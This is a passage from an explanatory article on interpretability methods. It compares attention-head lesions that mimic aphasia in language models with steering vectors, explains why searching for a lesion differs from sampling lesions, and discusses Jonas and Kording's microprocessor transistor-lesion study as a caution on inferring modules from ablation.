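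The type of aphasia also failed to carry over to other prompts. When the researchers gave different prompts to the models damaged to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, only one of 184 scored answers showed the intended type. The lesions still made the models worse at other tasks. Across all the successful lesions, the median number of short questions answered correctly fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. Broca's aphasia affects a person's speech on topics other than Cinderella, so these lesions reproduce a sample of the speech it causes without reproducing the disorder.

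The researchers had more success when they added the difference between the model's average activations on patients' and other speakers' transcripts to the residual stream. The intended type then appeared in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with one of 139 when they ablated heads in the same models. A model can therefore represent a style of impaired speech, but the ablated heads are not a module whose loss produces it.

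Ablating the heads only while the model wrote, and not while it read the prompt, removed the intended type of aphasia-like text in 53 of 54 cases. The damage therefore depends on how the model processes the request. But restoring one head at a time usually turned aphasia-like text into scrambled text rather than normal speech, so the loss of the target type does not by itself show recovery.

### Searching and sampling

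The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they ask different questions. Roll and colleagues measured what damage usually does, while the head search looked for any damage that produces a chosen result. Both results can hold in the same model. If one lesion in 1,000 gives Broca-like text, a broad sample will contain almost none, but a search through $n$ independent lesions will find at least one with probability

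$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

This is 63% for 1,000 lesions and over 99% for 5,000. A classifier that guides the search can succeed with far fewer.

Some of the disagreement could also come from other differences between the two studies. One damaged a single matrix at a time and compared rates of symptoms across many answers, while the other damaged combinations of heads, sometimes dozens or more, and judged one text. An obvious next experiment would be to run the broad sample and the search on the same models with the same scoring.

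A match found by searching should be tested on something the search did not use. The attention-head lesions failed such a test when the prompt changed, and Yang and colleagues have not yet run one. They hope damaged models could eventually serve as "digital twins" for choosing a patient's treatment, but so far they have matched each patient only on a single naming test, taken once. A useful twin would also have to predict how the patient repeats sentences, understands speech or responds to therapy.

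### Lesioning a microprocessor

Even perfectly controlled damage can reveal little about how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip ran early home computers, and a close variant ran the Atari games console. Jonas and Kording simulated the 6502's 3,510 transistors, disabled each one in turn, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

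Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. Each transistor helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that a particular game may happen to need when the others do not. It would therefore be wrong to infer, by the usual logic, that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

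The same mistake is easy to make with language models, because a head that matters for arithmetic and not for grammar might do something more basic that only the arithmetic prompts require. Testing more tasks helps but does not remove the problem, because an untested task might also need the head. Heads and neurons, like transistors, may also be too small to reveal the real organisation, or may not match its boundaries. The chip has modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit for arithmetic, but disabling single transistors did not reveal them. Failing to find selective damage is therefore weak evidence that a model has no modules.

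Other parts of the objection apply less well to language models. Jonas and Kording could only observe whether a whole game started, and they suggest that the results would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can come much closer to this with a language model by comparing two prompts that differ in one detail, measuring small changes in probability, and swapping in an activation from the other prompt instead of destroying the component. However, ablation can understate the importance of a model's attention head. Many single transistors are indispensable to the chip, but a model can often lose an important head with little visible effect because other components compensate.

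Ablation is also only one source of evidence. Researchers identified the name mover heads partly by observing what they attend to and what they write, much as an engineer would explain the chip by describing each part's inputs and what it does with them.

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that are already understood before trusting them on brains. Interpretability researchers can do this with transformers compiled from a known program. Miller and colleagues used such transformers to discover that an earlier project had judged search methods against the wrong kind of ablation.
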